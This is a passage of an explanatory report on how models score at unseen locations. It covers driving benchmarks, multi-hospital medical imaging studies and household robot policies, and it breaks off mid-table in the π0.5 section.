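Conclusions about how to build the models were less reliable. MapTR compared methods of converting camera images into a view from above and found one best on the original split. When Lilja and colleagues repeated the comparison on nuScenes streets not seen in training, two other methods scored slightly higher, but the margins were too small to pick a winner. MapTRv2 also reported that training the model to estimate distances as a side task raised its score from 56.6 to 59.8. The side task gave no significant gain on the new nuScenes split, and on the new Argoverse 2 split the score was 48.8 with or without it.

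### From drawing roads to driving on them

A car doesn't need a perfect map to drive well, so these results don't show how much the overlap matters for driving itself. Many researchers now build end-to-end driving policies, which go straight from sensor readings to a planned path, and test them on a benchmark called NAVSIM. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) describes how the benchmark's first version works. The policy receives the sensor readings from one moment of a real drive and plans the next four seconds. A simulator then plays out the plan while the other vehicles move as they did in the real drive. The score, from 0 to 100, is a weighted average of progress, comfort and how close in time the car comes to a collision, multiplied by penalties for causing a collision or leaving the road. A plan that takes the car off the road therefore scores 0, however smooth it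 is.

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They made a geographic split that cut this to 0.2% and kept all four of the benchmark's cities (Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore) in the training, validation and test sets. They trained the same four policies on both splits. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar, while Latent TransFuser (LTF) and DrivoR, a recent leader on the benchmark, use only cameras. Ego-MLP receives only the car's own motion, so it cannot recognize a place.

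Poh and colleagues found small differences when they tested each policy on the test set of its own split. DiffusionDrive scored 2.1 points lower on the new split, DrivoR 1.4 lower and LTF 0.3 lower, while Ego-MLP scored 2.3 points higher. These scores are not directly comparable because the two test sets are not equally difficult. Las Vegas supplies 56% of the new test scenes and 34% of the original ones, and the training sets also differ in their mix of cities.

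They therefore compared the policies on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set. The original training set often included other drives through the same places, but the new one did not.

| Policy | Trained on original split | Trained on new split | Drop | Share of scenes scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 5.4% → 10.6% |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 12.1% → 15.1% |
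| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 2.7% → 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 28.4% → 30.1% |

These drops are close to familiarity gains, because both versions of each policy were tested on the same scenes after training on nearly equal amounts of data (85,109 and 83,945 scenes). But the mixture of cities in training differed. Ego-MLP's 1.5-point drop is a rough estimate of that difference's effect, since the policy cannot remember streets. Subtracting it leaves between 2 and 5 points for the other three policies.

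The drops are also larger than chance would explain. Poh and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap that resampled whole drives, and the 95% interval for DiffusionDrive's drop was 4.7 to 7.6 points. They trained DiffusionDrive and LTF three times on each split, and the original-split version scored higher in every pairing. They trained DrivoR and Ego-MLP only once per split.

### Where the advantage appeared

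Poh and colleagues sorted the 7,941 scenes by whether a training drive from the original split had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. In the 6,769 scenes where one had, training on the original split gave DiffusionDrive a 6.9-point advantage. In the other 1,172, the advantage was 0.7 points, which is within the noise. DrivoR's advantage was 4.0 points in the first group and 0.3 in the second, while Ego-MLP's hardly differed between the two. If the original split had simply been better training data, its advantage should have appeared on all streets.

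The version of LTF trained on the new split scored 2.8 points higher at places without a training drive. Poh and colleagues traced this to about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore, and the difference nearly disappeared without them.

The advantage was greatest within 2 metres of a training drive and indistinguishable from zero beyond 5 metres, so for driving scores, a test street doesn't have to be far from the training streets. Mapping models may need a wider gap because they draw a much wider area. *Uncertainty-Instructed Structure Injection for Generalizable HD Map Construction* (2025) counts overlap within 30 metres of the car, and by that measure a regional split of nuScenes still had 11% overlap.

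Poh and colleagues also compared the original and new versions of DiffusionDrive on scenes that only the original had trained on. The original's advantage was about 7 points, almost the same as at places it had trained on only through other drives. Training on the same street therefore helped nearly as much as training on the test scene itself.

### Why driving scores and map scores fall by different amounts

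DiffusionDrive and LTF draw a map as a side task, so Poh and colleagues could compare the drop in map accuracy with the drop in driving score within one policy. They scored each map by dividing the area it shared with the true map by the total area the two covered. For lane centre lines, DiffusionDrive's map score fell from 0.34 to 0.12, or about two thirds, while its driving score fell by 7%.

Driving scores can stay high because planning four seconds ahead requires little map information. The car's current speed and direction already determine much of the path, so Ego-MLP can score above 60 without camera or lidar data. Poh and colleagues also found scenes in which policies with poor maps drove well.

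Most of the drop in average score came from plans that failed completely. In scenes that still scored above 0, no policy lost more than 1.4 points on average, but the share of scenes scoring 0 about doubled for DiffusionDrive and DrivoR. On one narrow road in Pittsburgh, DiffusionDrive and LTF scored 98 after training on the original split. The versions trained on the new split steered a few tens of centimetres further left, drove off the road and scored 0. Small errors can also cause complete failure in robot manipulation, such as when a gripper closes two centimetres from a bottle.

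Some driving measures worsen more sharply than map scores. Poh and colleagues also trained SparseDrive, another end-to-end policy, on the original nuScenes split and on the geographic split by Lilja and colleagues. Its map score fell 59%, from 55.1 on the original split to 22.3 on the geographic one. The average distance between its planned path and the human driver's rose 25%, from 0.61 to 0.76 metres, but the share of its plans that led to a collision rose roughly tenfold, from 0.08% to 0.79%. Its score for detecting vehicles and other objects also fell, from 0.42 to 0.33. The test streets differ between the two splits, so some of these losses may come from harder scenes or a different mix of training data.

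The map task doesn't cause the memorization. When Poh and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive and LTF without it, DiffusionDrive's gap between the splits stayed at about 5.5 points, and LTF's grew from 3.5 to 5.8. DrivoR, which has no map task, lost nearly as much as LTF.

### A conflicting result from Pittsburgh

A few months earlier, Löwens and colleagues had reached a different conclusion, that memorizing locations was unlikely to be the main reason for high scores. When they removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and tested DrivoR there on NAVSIM's second version, its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. They also removed two towns from the training data for Bench2Drive, a simulated benchmark with longer routes and more traffic, and DrivoR's score there hardly changed (61.0 and 61.2).

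Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with DiffusionDrive and LTF on recorded scenes from the first version of NAVSIM. Both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one in the other cities, while Ego-MLP lost 3.3 in Pittsburgh. On the recorded scenes in the second version, DiffusionDrive and LTF lost 19 and 16 points.

The two studies tested different policies, but that probably doesn't fully explain their different results. On the first version of NAVSIM, DrivoR also did 9.1 points worse at Pittsburgh places that only its original-split version had passed in training. The tests also differ, because NAVSIM's second version adds a stage with artificial images of the scene from positions off the recorded path. A policy that has memorized the path earlier drivers took might benefit less from it when starting somewhere else. Poh and colleagues did not test this stage.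 Their evidence is stronger for recorded scenes because it covers more policies and includes repeated training runs and intervals. The result from Löwens and colleagues may still be right for tests that start the car in unusual positions.

Another experiment by Löwens and colleagues helps to explain why remembered streets are so valuable on NAVSIM. They took away DrivoR's cameras and instead gave it stored information from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the car. It could then know the road but not the current traffic. They also tested it with neither:

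| What DrivoR receives, besides the car's own motion | NAVSIM, first version | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Current camera images | 93.7 | 61.0 |
| Information from earlier drives | 91.1 | 34.7 |
| Neither | 72.9 | 11.6 |

On NAVSIM, information about the street from earlier drives was almost as useful as camera images. The car's own motion often supplied the rest of what the policy needed, because a car approaching a red light is usually already braking when the scene begins. Information from earlier drives was a poor substitute for cameras on Bench2Drive, where each route starts with the car standing still and traffic develops for much longer. A geographic split removes the advantage of remembered streets, but NAVSIM would still rarely require the policy to react to other vehicles.

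### Separating remembered places from real differences

A policy trained in Boston and tested in Singapore cannot rely on streets it memorized, and it also has to drive on the other side of the road. Either change could cause a low score in Singapore.

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy on 3,200 recorded traffic scenarios from Boston and tested it on scenarios from Singapore. The policy receives only the positions of nearby lanes, road edges and vehicles, with no camera images, so it cannot recognize a building. Its success rate, the share of cars that reached their goal in time, was 42%, compared with 55% for a policy trained in the same way on 3,200 Singapore scenarios. Since the local policy also had a 45% failure rate, many of the Boston policy's failures cannot be attributed to the change of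 city.

They then built a simulator from Singapore's lane maps, speed limits and traffic density, and had copies of the Boston policy practise together in it, without any recordings of Singapore drivers. Success rose to between 87% and 94%, and off-road failures fell from 36% of trials to under 1%. Similar practice on Boston's roads helped much less in Singapore, so the policy had mainly lacked experience of Singapore's road layout and traffic direction. This is a good way to prepare for a known city, but that city then counts as a seen site.

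Published comparisons are rougher for models that use cameras. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on nuScenes data from Singapore alone with models trained on data from both Singapore and Boston, testing all of them in Boston. Without Boston training data, map accuracy fell from 76.0 to 43.5, and the average error in the planned path rose from 0.87 to 1.05 metres. As in the NAVSIM study, mapping worsened far more than planning. But the models with Boston data had more than twice as many training samples, so it is unclear how much of either gap is due to geography.

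Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, measured how much fine-tuning on local data helps a driving model in a new city. SparseDrive, trained in Boston, had an average path error of 0.90 metres in Singapore, which fell to 0.54 after fine-tuning on Singapore data. In the other direction, the error fell from 1.01 to 0.67. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the local data cut the error to 0.77 in Boston but only to 0.89 in Singapore. An operator therefore can't assume that fine-tuning on a customer's first few episodes will be enough.

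These figures probably combine the benefit of learning local driving habits with the benefit of remembering particular streets. Yasarla and colleagues tested on the standard nuScenes validation drives, most of which repeat streets from the training drives. Fine-tuning on Singapore data can therefore teach a policy the layout of the test streets as well as teaching it to keep left. A developer could separate the two benefits by fine-tuning on some districts of Singapore and testing both there and in other districts. The gain in the other districts would come from learning how people drive in Singapore, and any extra gain in the familiar districts would come largely from remembering streets.

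### How companies enter a new city

Companies that run self-driving cars usually expand one city at a time. According to Wang and colleagues, they typically collect human driving data in the new city and fine-tune the policy on it. The paper gives the example of Waymo, which planned to begin collecting data in Tokyo with human drivers, as Reuters reported in April 2025. It also cites a 500-city tour by the British company Wayve. By its account, Wayve's large driving model could manage without local data in cities similar to its training cities, but needed local driving data where traffic patterns were very different.

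A company that wants to operate in Tokyo has good reason to collect data there first. To predict how its policy will do in the next city after Tokyo, though, the useful score is the one the policy gets in Tokyo before training on any local data. If the company records this score, with a safety driver on board, each time it expands, it gets a test at a held-out site without training an extra policy. These scores would come only from cities the company chose to enter, and it may well have chosen the easier ones first.

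## What do multi-hospital imaging studies show?

Medical imaging researchers have tested many models at hospitals that supplied no training data, and most of the models scored lower there. The typical drop is modest, but a few models did little better than guessing. The results show how easily a network learns to recognize where an image came from, and how much that can raise its score. They can't show how a robot's small errors add up over a task, because these models read an image and output a probability of disease.

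### How to read an AUC

Most of these studies report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the ranking score introduced earlier. Suppose a model estimates the probability of pneumonia from five patients' X-rays. It gives the two patients with pneumonia 0.9 and 0.4, and the three without it 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the model gives the patient with pneumonia the higher probability in five, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

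The curve in the name comes from varying the threshold, the probability above which the model raises an alert. With a lower threshold, the model catches a larger share of the sick patients (higher sensitivity) but clears a smaller share of the healthy ones (lower specificity). The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy patients who trigger false alarms at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one.

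Because the AUC covers every threshold, it can stay high at a new hospital even when the old threshold triggers far too many alerts. It also depends on which patients with and without the condition are compared, which matters when a test set mixes hospitals.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

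They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. Each NIH and Mount Sinai patient's images went entirely into training, tuning or testing, so no network could score well by recognizing a patient. They kept all the Indiana images for testing. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia:

| Trained on | NIH patients | Mount Sinai patients | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana patients |
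|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between a network's score on new patients from the hospitals where it was trained and its score on patients from elsewhere. The outside score was significantly lower in three. The other two comparisons tested networks trained at a single hospital on images from Indiana, where only 39 images showed pneumonia, too few to detect a small drop.

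The two-site calculation used earlier for sites A and B also applies to the NIH and Mount Sinai figures. Models trained on local data scored higher than those trained on the other hospital's data, by 0.033 at NIH (0.750 − 0.717) and 0.107 at Mount Sinai (0.802 − 0.695), or 0.07 on average. However, the training sets weren't matched. NIH supplied more than twice as many images, and Mount Sinai had more than ten times as many pneumonia cases. The labels also differed, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

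### Why the pooled score was so high

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled patients, far above its score at either hospital alone. It was hardly better at reading X-rays than the single-hospital networks, which did about as well on their own patients. The higher pooled score came from ranking pairs of patients from different hospitals.

Consider a rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. For a random pair, there are three possibilities:

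- The sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH (0.92 × 0.80, or about 74% of pairs). The rule is right.
- The sick patient is from NIH and the healthy one from Mount Sinai (0.08 × 0.20, or about 2%). The rule is wrong.
- Both are from the same hospital (about 25%). The rule can't separate them, and a tie counts as half.

The AUC is therefore about 0.74 + 0.12 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule, higher than the AUC of any of their networks within a single hospital.

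A network can use this rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Hiding the token would not have removed all the clues, because when they divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence from each of 36 regions on average.

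They then varied the strength of the cue. They built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. Only the division of the cases between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on pooled patients | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
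| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the two hospitals had equal rates, the pooled score nearly matched the Indiana score. As the rates became more unequal, the pooled score overstated the Indiana score by more. The Indiana score also fell, which suggests that networks with a strong hospital cue learned less about lungs. The evidence for this drop is weaker because the Indiana scores have margins of error of about 0.09 either way.

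In the original experiment, the pooled network scored 0.931 on the pooled test and 0.815 at Indiana. It did as well at Indiana as within Mount Sinai (0.805) and better than within NIH (0.733). It was also the best of the three networks at Indiana. Training on two hospitals probably helped at the third, even though the pooled test greatly overestimated the network's performance there.

One part of this problem doesn't affect robot success rates, because an average over twelve warehouses can't be higher than the rate in the best one. But an operator might also train a model to predict which picks will fail, so that a person can take over. If most failures happen in two warehouses, that model can have a high pooled AUC just by recognizing those buildings, but it will be little help in choosing which picks there to hand over.

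Similar cues exist within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. Zech and colleagues later found that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The warehouse equivalent is a bay with its own camera model and mix of products.

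### Stains and scanners in tumour slides

To examine a tumour, a laboratory freezes the tissue or preserves it in wax, slices it, stains it with two dyes and scans the slide. Dye strength, staining time, scanner and image compression all vary between laboratories. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) examines how these differences affect models trained on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection with more than 20,000 slide images from many hospitals.

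In one study, networks trained to name the hospital that had submitted each slide reached average AUCs of 0.964 to 0.998 across six kinds of cancer. Standard methods of evening out the slides' colours lowered the average AUC, but it stayed above 0.85. Patients' clinical details identified the hospital much less well, with an average AUC of 0.623, so most of what identifies a hospital probably comes from how laboratories handle the slides.

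Howard and colleagues then measured how much the signature helps with other predictions, using preserved-site cross-validation. They divided the patients into three groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the other two. Standard cross-validation spreads each hospital's patients over all three groups, whereas the preserved-site version keeps each hospital in a single group, so each test leaves several hospitals out of training.

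Whole hospitals are harder to divide evenly than patients. If one hospital supplied most of the cases of a rare mutation, that hospital's group will have too many and the others too few. Howard and colleagues therefore use an optimization program to assign hospitals so that the proportion of patients with a given feature is as equal as possible across groups. For 32 of the 58 features they studied, the balance was as good as in the standard version. Seven were badly unbalanced, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed.

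When no hospital's patients appeared in both the training and test sets, the AUC was 0.069 lower on average than under standard cross-validation. The change ranged from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. Of the 56 features that looked predictable under standard cross-validation, 20 were no longer detectable when hospitals were kept separate. The comparison comes close to measuring the gain from testing at hospitals seen in training, because each patient is tested once under each scheme and the training sets are about the same size.

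| Prediction | Hospitals shared | Hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| *RHOA* mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| *ALK* gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three years without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous (mucus-producing) type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

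Predictions of features that pathologists can see under a microscope held up much better. Accuracy was no different for tumour grade in head and neck cancer or for HER2 status in breast cancer (whether the tumour makes too much of a growth-related protein). It fell very little for hormone-receptor status and for distinguishing the two main types of breast cancer. Some mutations also remained predictable, including *BRAF* in colorectal cancer. Models for that mutation had already worked on patients from outside the collection, which is some evidence that the method identifies which predictions are likely to work at new hospitals.

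The University of Chicago was the only hospital in the breast cancer data where most patients had African ancestry. Models trained on some of its slides were more likely to label its European patients as African, apparently because they had learned to use the hospital's staining as a shortcut for identifying African ancestry. This check covered only 20 patients, three of them European.

Howard and colleagues warn that preserved-site testing can hide a real biological link that appears at only one hospital. Some of the mutations are also rare, so chance may explain part of the decline in their scores. Scores well below 0.5, such as 0.417, are worse than guessing and probably reflect chance or differences between the hospital groups.

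### Signatures in newer pathology models

Many pathology researchers now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge number of unlabelled slides. It turns each small image of tissue into an embedding, a list of numbers that a simpler model can use to predict cancer type or other properties. If the embedding contains information about which hospital a slide came from, every model built on it inherits that information, much as a robot policy inherits what its base model learned.

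De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on tissue from five medical centres and five kinds of cancer. A simple classifier working from the embeddings named the centre correctly 93% to 99% of the time. It named the cancer type correctly only 69% to 83% of the time. They also looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of each image, meaning the images with the most similar embeddings, and calculated a robustness index:

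- *R* = (number of neighbours with the same cancer type) / (number of neighbours from the same centre)

Both counts are totals over all the images. An index below 1 means embeddings group images by centre more than by disease. Virchow2 was the only model to score above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the original Phikon at 0.84, although its developers intended it as an improvement.

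The centre also influenced which mistakes were made. When a nearest-neighbour classifier chose the wrong cancer type, de Jong and colleagues checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre had no effect, a fifth of them would come from the same centre as the image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

De Jong and colleagues found that images a nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong because of the centre were also harder for a classifier that can weight the numbers in the embedding. This suggests that hospital information in an embedding can affect the final model, although a model may not always use it. They doubt that anyone can cleanly remove this information, because patients and diseases also differ between hospitals. The models that identified the cancer best also tended to identify the centre best, and Phikon-v2 led on both.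 Choosing a base model by its score at familiar hospitals could therefore favour one that encodes the hospital strongly, though de Jong and colleagues did not test the models at new centres. In driving, by contrast, the ranking of mapping models hardly changed on new streets.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues built a public benchmark called PathoROB in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025). analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes one of their examples, in which a model classified clearly malignant tissue as healthy because it came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy samples. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues compared 20 foundation models and found that none was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust. Correcting both the stain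 colours and the embeddings did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres.

That loss can be fairly small. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour. The best models lost 6–10% of their accuracy on slides stained at other institutions, and adding a few such slides to the classifier's training data greatly narrowed the gap. The study concludes that the output of foundation models such as UNI-v2 and TITAN reflects biology more than differences in staining and scanning. De Jong and colleagues found the opposite for most models, but they examined small patches of tissue. TITAN summarizes whole slides, and the soft-tissue study found such summaries less sensitive to the scanner.

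Developers can partly train the signature away. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) raised the PathoROB robustness index of every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366, and the scores converged at around 0.9. After fine-tuning, the embeddings grouped one dataset's cancer types slightly less well. Some of that loss may come from removing the shortcut, but only a test at new hospitals could confirm this.

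### How large the drop usually is

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms with reported internal and external results. Of these, 70 (81%) performed worse on the external data. The drop was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms (49%), and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). For an AUC, a drop from 0.90 to 0.85 means the model wrongly ranks 15% of pairs of patients, one with the condition and one without, instead of 10%.

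Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found 77 studies from 2015 to 2019 that allowed a direct comparison. Performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% reduction, and 78% of the studies lost 10% or less. The average is rough because the studies used different measures, including AUC, accuracy and the overlap between a drawn tumour outline and the true one. The two reviews cover some of the same years, so they are probably not independent.

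A more recent review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen et al., 2025), found only six studies that met its criteria. The median drop in AUC was about 0.03, but specificity fell by as much as 24 percentage points. The largest fall was for a model that detects neck fractures on CT scans. Its specificity was 94% on its original data and 70% on older trauma patients, while its sensitivity barely changed (85% and 86%). The false-alarm rate therefore rose fivefold, from 6% to 30%. The external test included only 100 patients, half of them with fractures.

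*Inconsistent Performance of Deep Learning Models on Mammogram Classification* found an especially large drop in performance. The researchers tested three published models, which had reported AUCs between 0.88 and 0.95, and three of their own on three outside datasets. The AUCs on those datasets ranged from 0.44 to 0.65.

Some hospitals' datasets are harder than others, which affects all these figures. Unless outside datasets are usually easier or usually harder, these differences should partly cancel across the 86 algorithms, so the average drop is more trustworthy than any single drop.

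### Why some models lose nothing

Some models do as well or better at a new hospital. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (Bravo-Gonzalez, Dominguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026), a review of models for an eye cancer, includes one with an AUC of 0.864 at the hospital that supplied its training data and 0.931 at the Mayo Clinic. Another scored 0.88 on both its own test set and an outside one, but it found every melanoma in the first set and only 80% in the second. These two sets were small, with 86 and 53 images.

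A model may score higher on outside images only because those patients were easier to diagnose. Yu and colleagues give this explanation in a passage quoted by Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*. The largest improvement in their review came from a public set of breast ultrasound images with very straightforward examples. They also suggest that markers or text printed on outside images may reveal the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues add that careful labels can raise a score, for example if the training hospital's labels came from error-prone software and a doctor chose clear examples for the outside set.

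Selective publication probably makes the typical drop look smaller than it is. A team that finds a 0.30 loss has less reason to publish the model, and a team with several outside datasets can report the one with the best result. Kelly and colleagues suspect publication bias because so many of the published models scored highly on both their own sites' data and outside data. Selection can also make the drop look larger. A study such as the mammogram comparison is worth publishing because the models failed, so the most dramatic failures may be no more typical than the successes.

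### A drop without a change of hospital

A model can score lower on new patients even at the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a model that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays from the University of Chicago's hospital. It scored 0.76 on test patients from its original dataset, which runs to February 2021, and 0.67 on 5,893 other patients from the same hospital. The second group's images run to January 2022, so many of its patients came later, although the dates overlap. An earlier study by the same research group found no explanation for the drop in age, sex, vaccination, disease severity, imaging equipment or dates.

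Shenouda and colleagues then retrained the model 200 times on random resamples of the original training patients. The average score was 0.71 on the original test patients and 0.66 on the second group, so the gap shrank from 0.09 to 0.05. The best of the 200 models scored 0.73 on the original test patients, still below the published 0.76. They conclude that the published score may have come from a lucky split of the data.

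The resampling method complicates this conclusion. Drawing patients with replacement left each training set with only about 63% of the different patients, which alone could lower a score. But the score on the second group fell only from 0.67 to 0.66, so luck in the original result probably explains much of the change. Similarly, a warehouse operator whose robot's score falls from 95% to 88% after a year may be comparing an ordinary result with a lucky one.

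### What happens as sites are added

The clearest evidence on the number of training sites comes from a study that used questionnaires instead of images. *Evaluating the generalisability of region-naïve machine learning algorithms* (Duta, Kariuki and colleagues, 2025) describes simple models trained to recognize epilepsy from eight questions, such as whether a person had ever bitten their tongue during an episode. The data covered 5,108 people at sites in South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda, Kenya and Ghana.

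In one study, researchers trained models at one site, then added the others one at a time, in every possible order. The median AUC at the training sites fell from 0.94 to 0.93, a change that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06). The median at sites not yet included rose from 0.90 to 0.92. With four sites in training, the average difference between seen and unseen sites was only 0.001.

A likely reason is that one site's data contains patterns that help only at that site. People with seizures reported appearing dazed more often than any other symptom at the Ugandan site, but it was one of the least reported symptoms at the Tanzanian site. For six of the eight questions, the same answer counted towards epilepsy in some single-site models and against it in others. A model trained on several sites can't rely on such patterns, so it performs slightly worse than a single-site model at the site where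 that model was trained, and better elsewhere.

The results for each site also show how misleading a simple drop can be:

| Site | Trained and tested there | Trained there, tested at the other sites | Trained at the other four, tested there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agincourt, South Africa | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Ifakara, Tanzania | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Iganga, Uganda | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Kilifi, Kenya | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
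| Kintampo, Ghana | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The Kilifi model had the largest drop, from 0.97 to 0.84. Yet a model trained at the other four sites also scored 0.97 in Kilifi. People with epilepsy in Kilifi were evidently easier to identify, and much of the drop came from moving to harder sites. At all five sites, data from the other four was about as good as local data. This comparison shows how a model from elsewhere would perform relative to one built locally, but it doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity, because four sites supply more data than one.

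Imaging studies only partly agree that training at more hospitals reduces the drop in performance at new ones. Suleman and colleagues saw smaller drops among models trained at several centres, but six studies are weak evidence. Yu and colleagues found no significant link between the number of institutions in the training data and external performance. The pneumonia study suggests one reason, which is that pooling data from several hospitals adds variety but can also let a model use the hospital as a cue. Similarly, an operator that adds warehouses to its training data can expect its robots' scores at seen and unseen sites to converge only if the new warehouses don't each have their own products or tasks.

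Even if a model has a similar AUC at a new site, its threshold for a positive diagnosis still has to be set. When Duta and colleagues moved this threshold from 0.2 to 0.8, accuracy rose at some sites and fell at others, by an average of 10%. This supports local validation. For a robot, the equivalent threshold would be the confidence level at which it stops and calls for help.

### What the reporting rules ask

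Medical reporting guidelines have begun to reflect these findings. Suleman and colleagues write that two of them, TRIPOD-AI and DECIDE-AI, call for transparent validation and external testing. Researchers who follow TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, report how the development and test data differ, including in healthcare setting, and how they handled differences in performance between clusters such as hospitals. The checklist doesn't require them to hold hospitals out, so a team that tested only on patients from its training hospitals can comply by describing the test accurately.

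In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration, with its Canadian and British counterparts, published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under one of them, developers should keep training and test data independent and address possible sources of dependence, including the patient, the way the data was acquired, and the site. Separating patients was not enough for the pneumonia network, whose pooled test kept patients apart and still overstated its performance.

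*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) examined 213 studies published between 2018 and March 2026. Only 18.8% tested their model on external data, and none reported how much performance dropped when image quality or the source of the images changed.

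## How do robots perform in homes and rooms kept out of training?

Some recent robot policies work well in homes that supplied no training data. In the most direct comparison, one of them did about as well as a policy trained on data from the test rooms. Developers seldom run that comparison. Physical Intelligence noted in its 2025 paper on the household policy π0.5 that developers usually test vision-language-action models in places that closely match the training data. Those who test elsewhere use "unseen" for anything from another workbench in the same fleet to a home the robot has never entered.

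### The π0.5 experiment

π0.5 controls wheeled robots with two arms that tidy kitchens and bedrooms. The company trained it on about 400 hours of recordings of such robots in roughly 100 homes, plus a far larger mixture of other data. The mixture included recordings of lighter arms that staff could carry from home to home, recordings of many robots in laboratories, and captioned images from the web. Household recordings from the wheeled robots made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training.

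To test how much the number of homes matters, the company trained six policies on wheeled-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. All six had first trained on the robot recordings in the mixture. The engineers set the length of training so that every policy saw the same number of distinct samples, which gave the 104-location policy more variety than the 3-location policy but no more wheeled-robot data. The location counts exclude the other arms in the mixture, which had worked in many homes, so even the 3-location policy had some training data from other kitchens.

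The company tested the policies in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not used in training. It set these rooms up so it could repeat trials under the same conditions. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, put an item in a drawer, put laundry in a basket and make a bed. Each task had a points scale. For the drawer, the robot earned a point each for picking up the item, opening the drawer, putting the item in and closing the drawer. The score is the share of available points, so a robot that gets half the dishes into the sink scores about 50%.

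Average scores generally rose with the number of locations. The company also trained a control policy with data from the test rooms, and the 104-location policy scored about the same. Two further policies skipped the mixture and trained directly on wheeled-robot data, either from the test rooms or from the 104 locations:

| | Wheeled-robot data from 104 other locations | Wheeled-robot data from the test rooms |
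|---|---|---|
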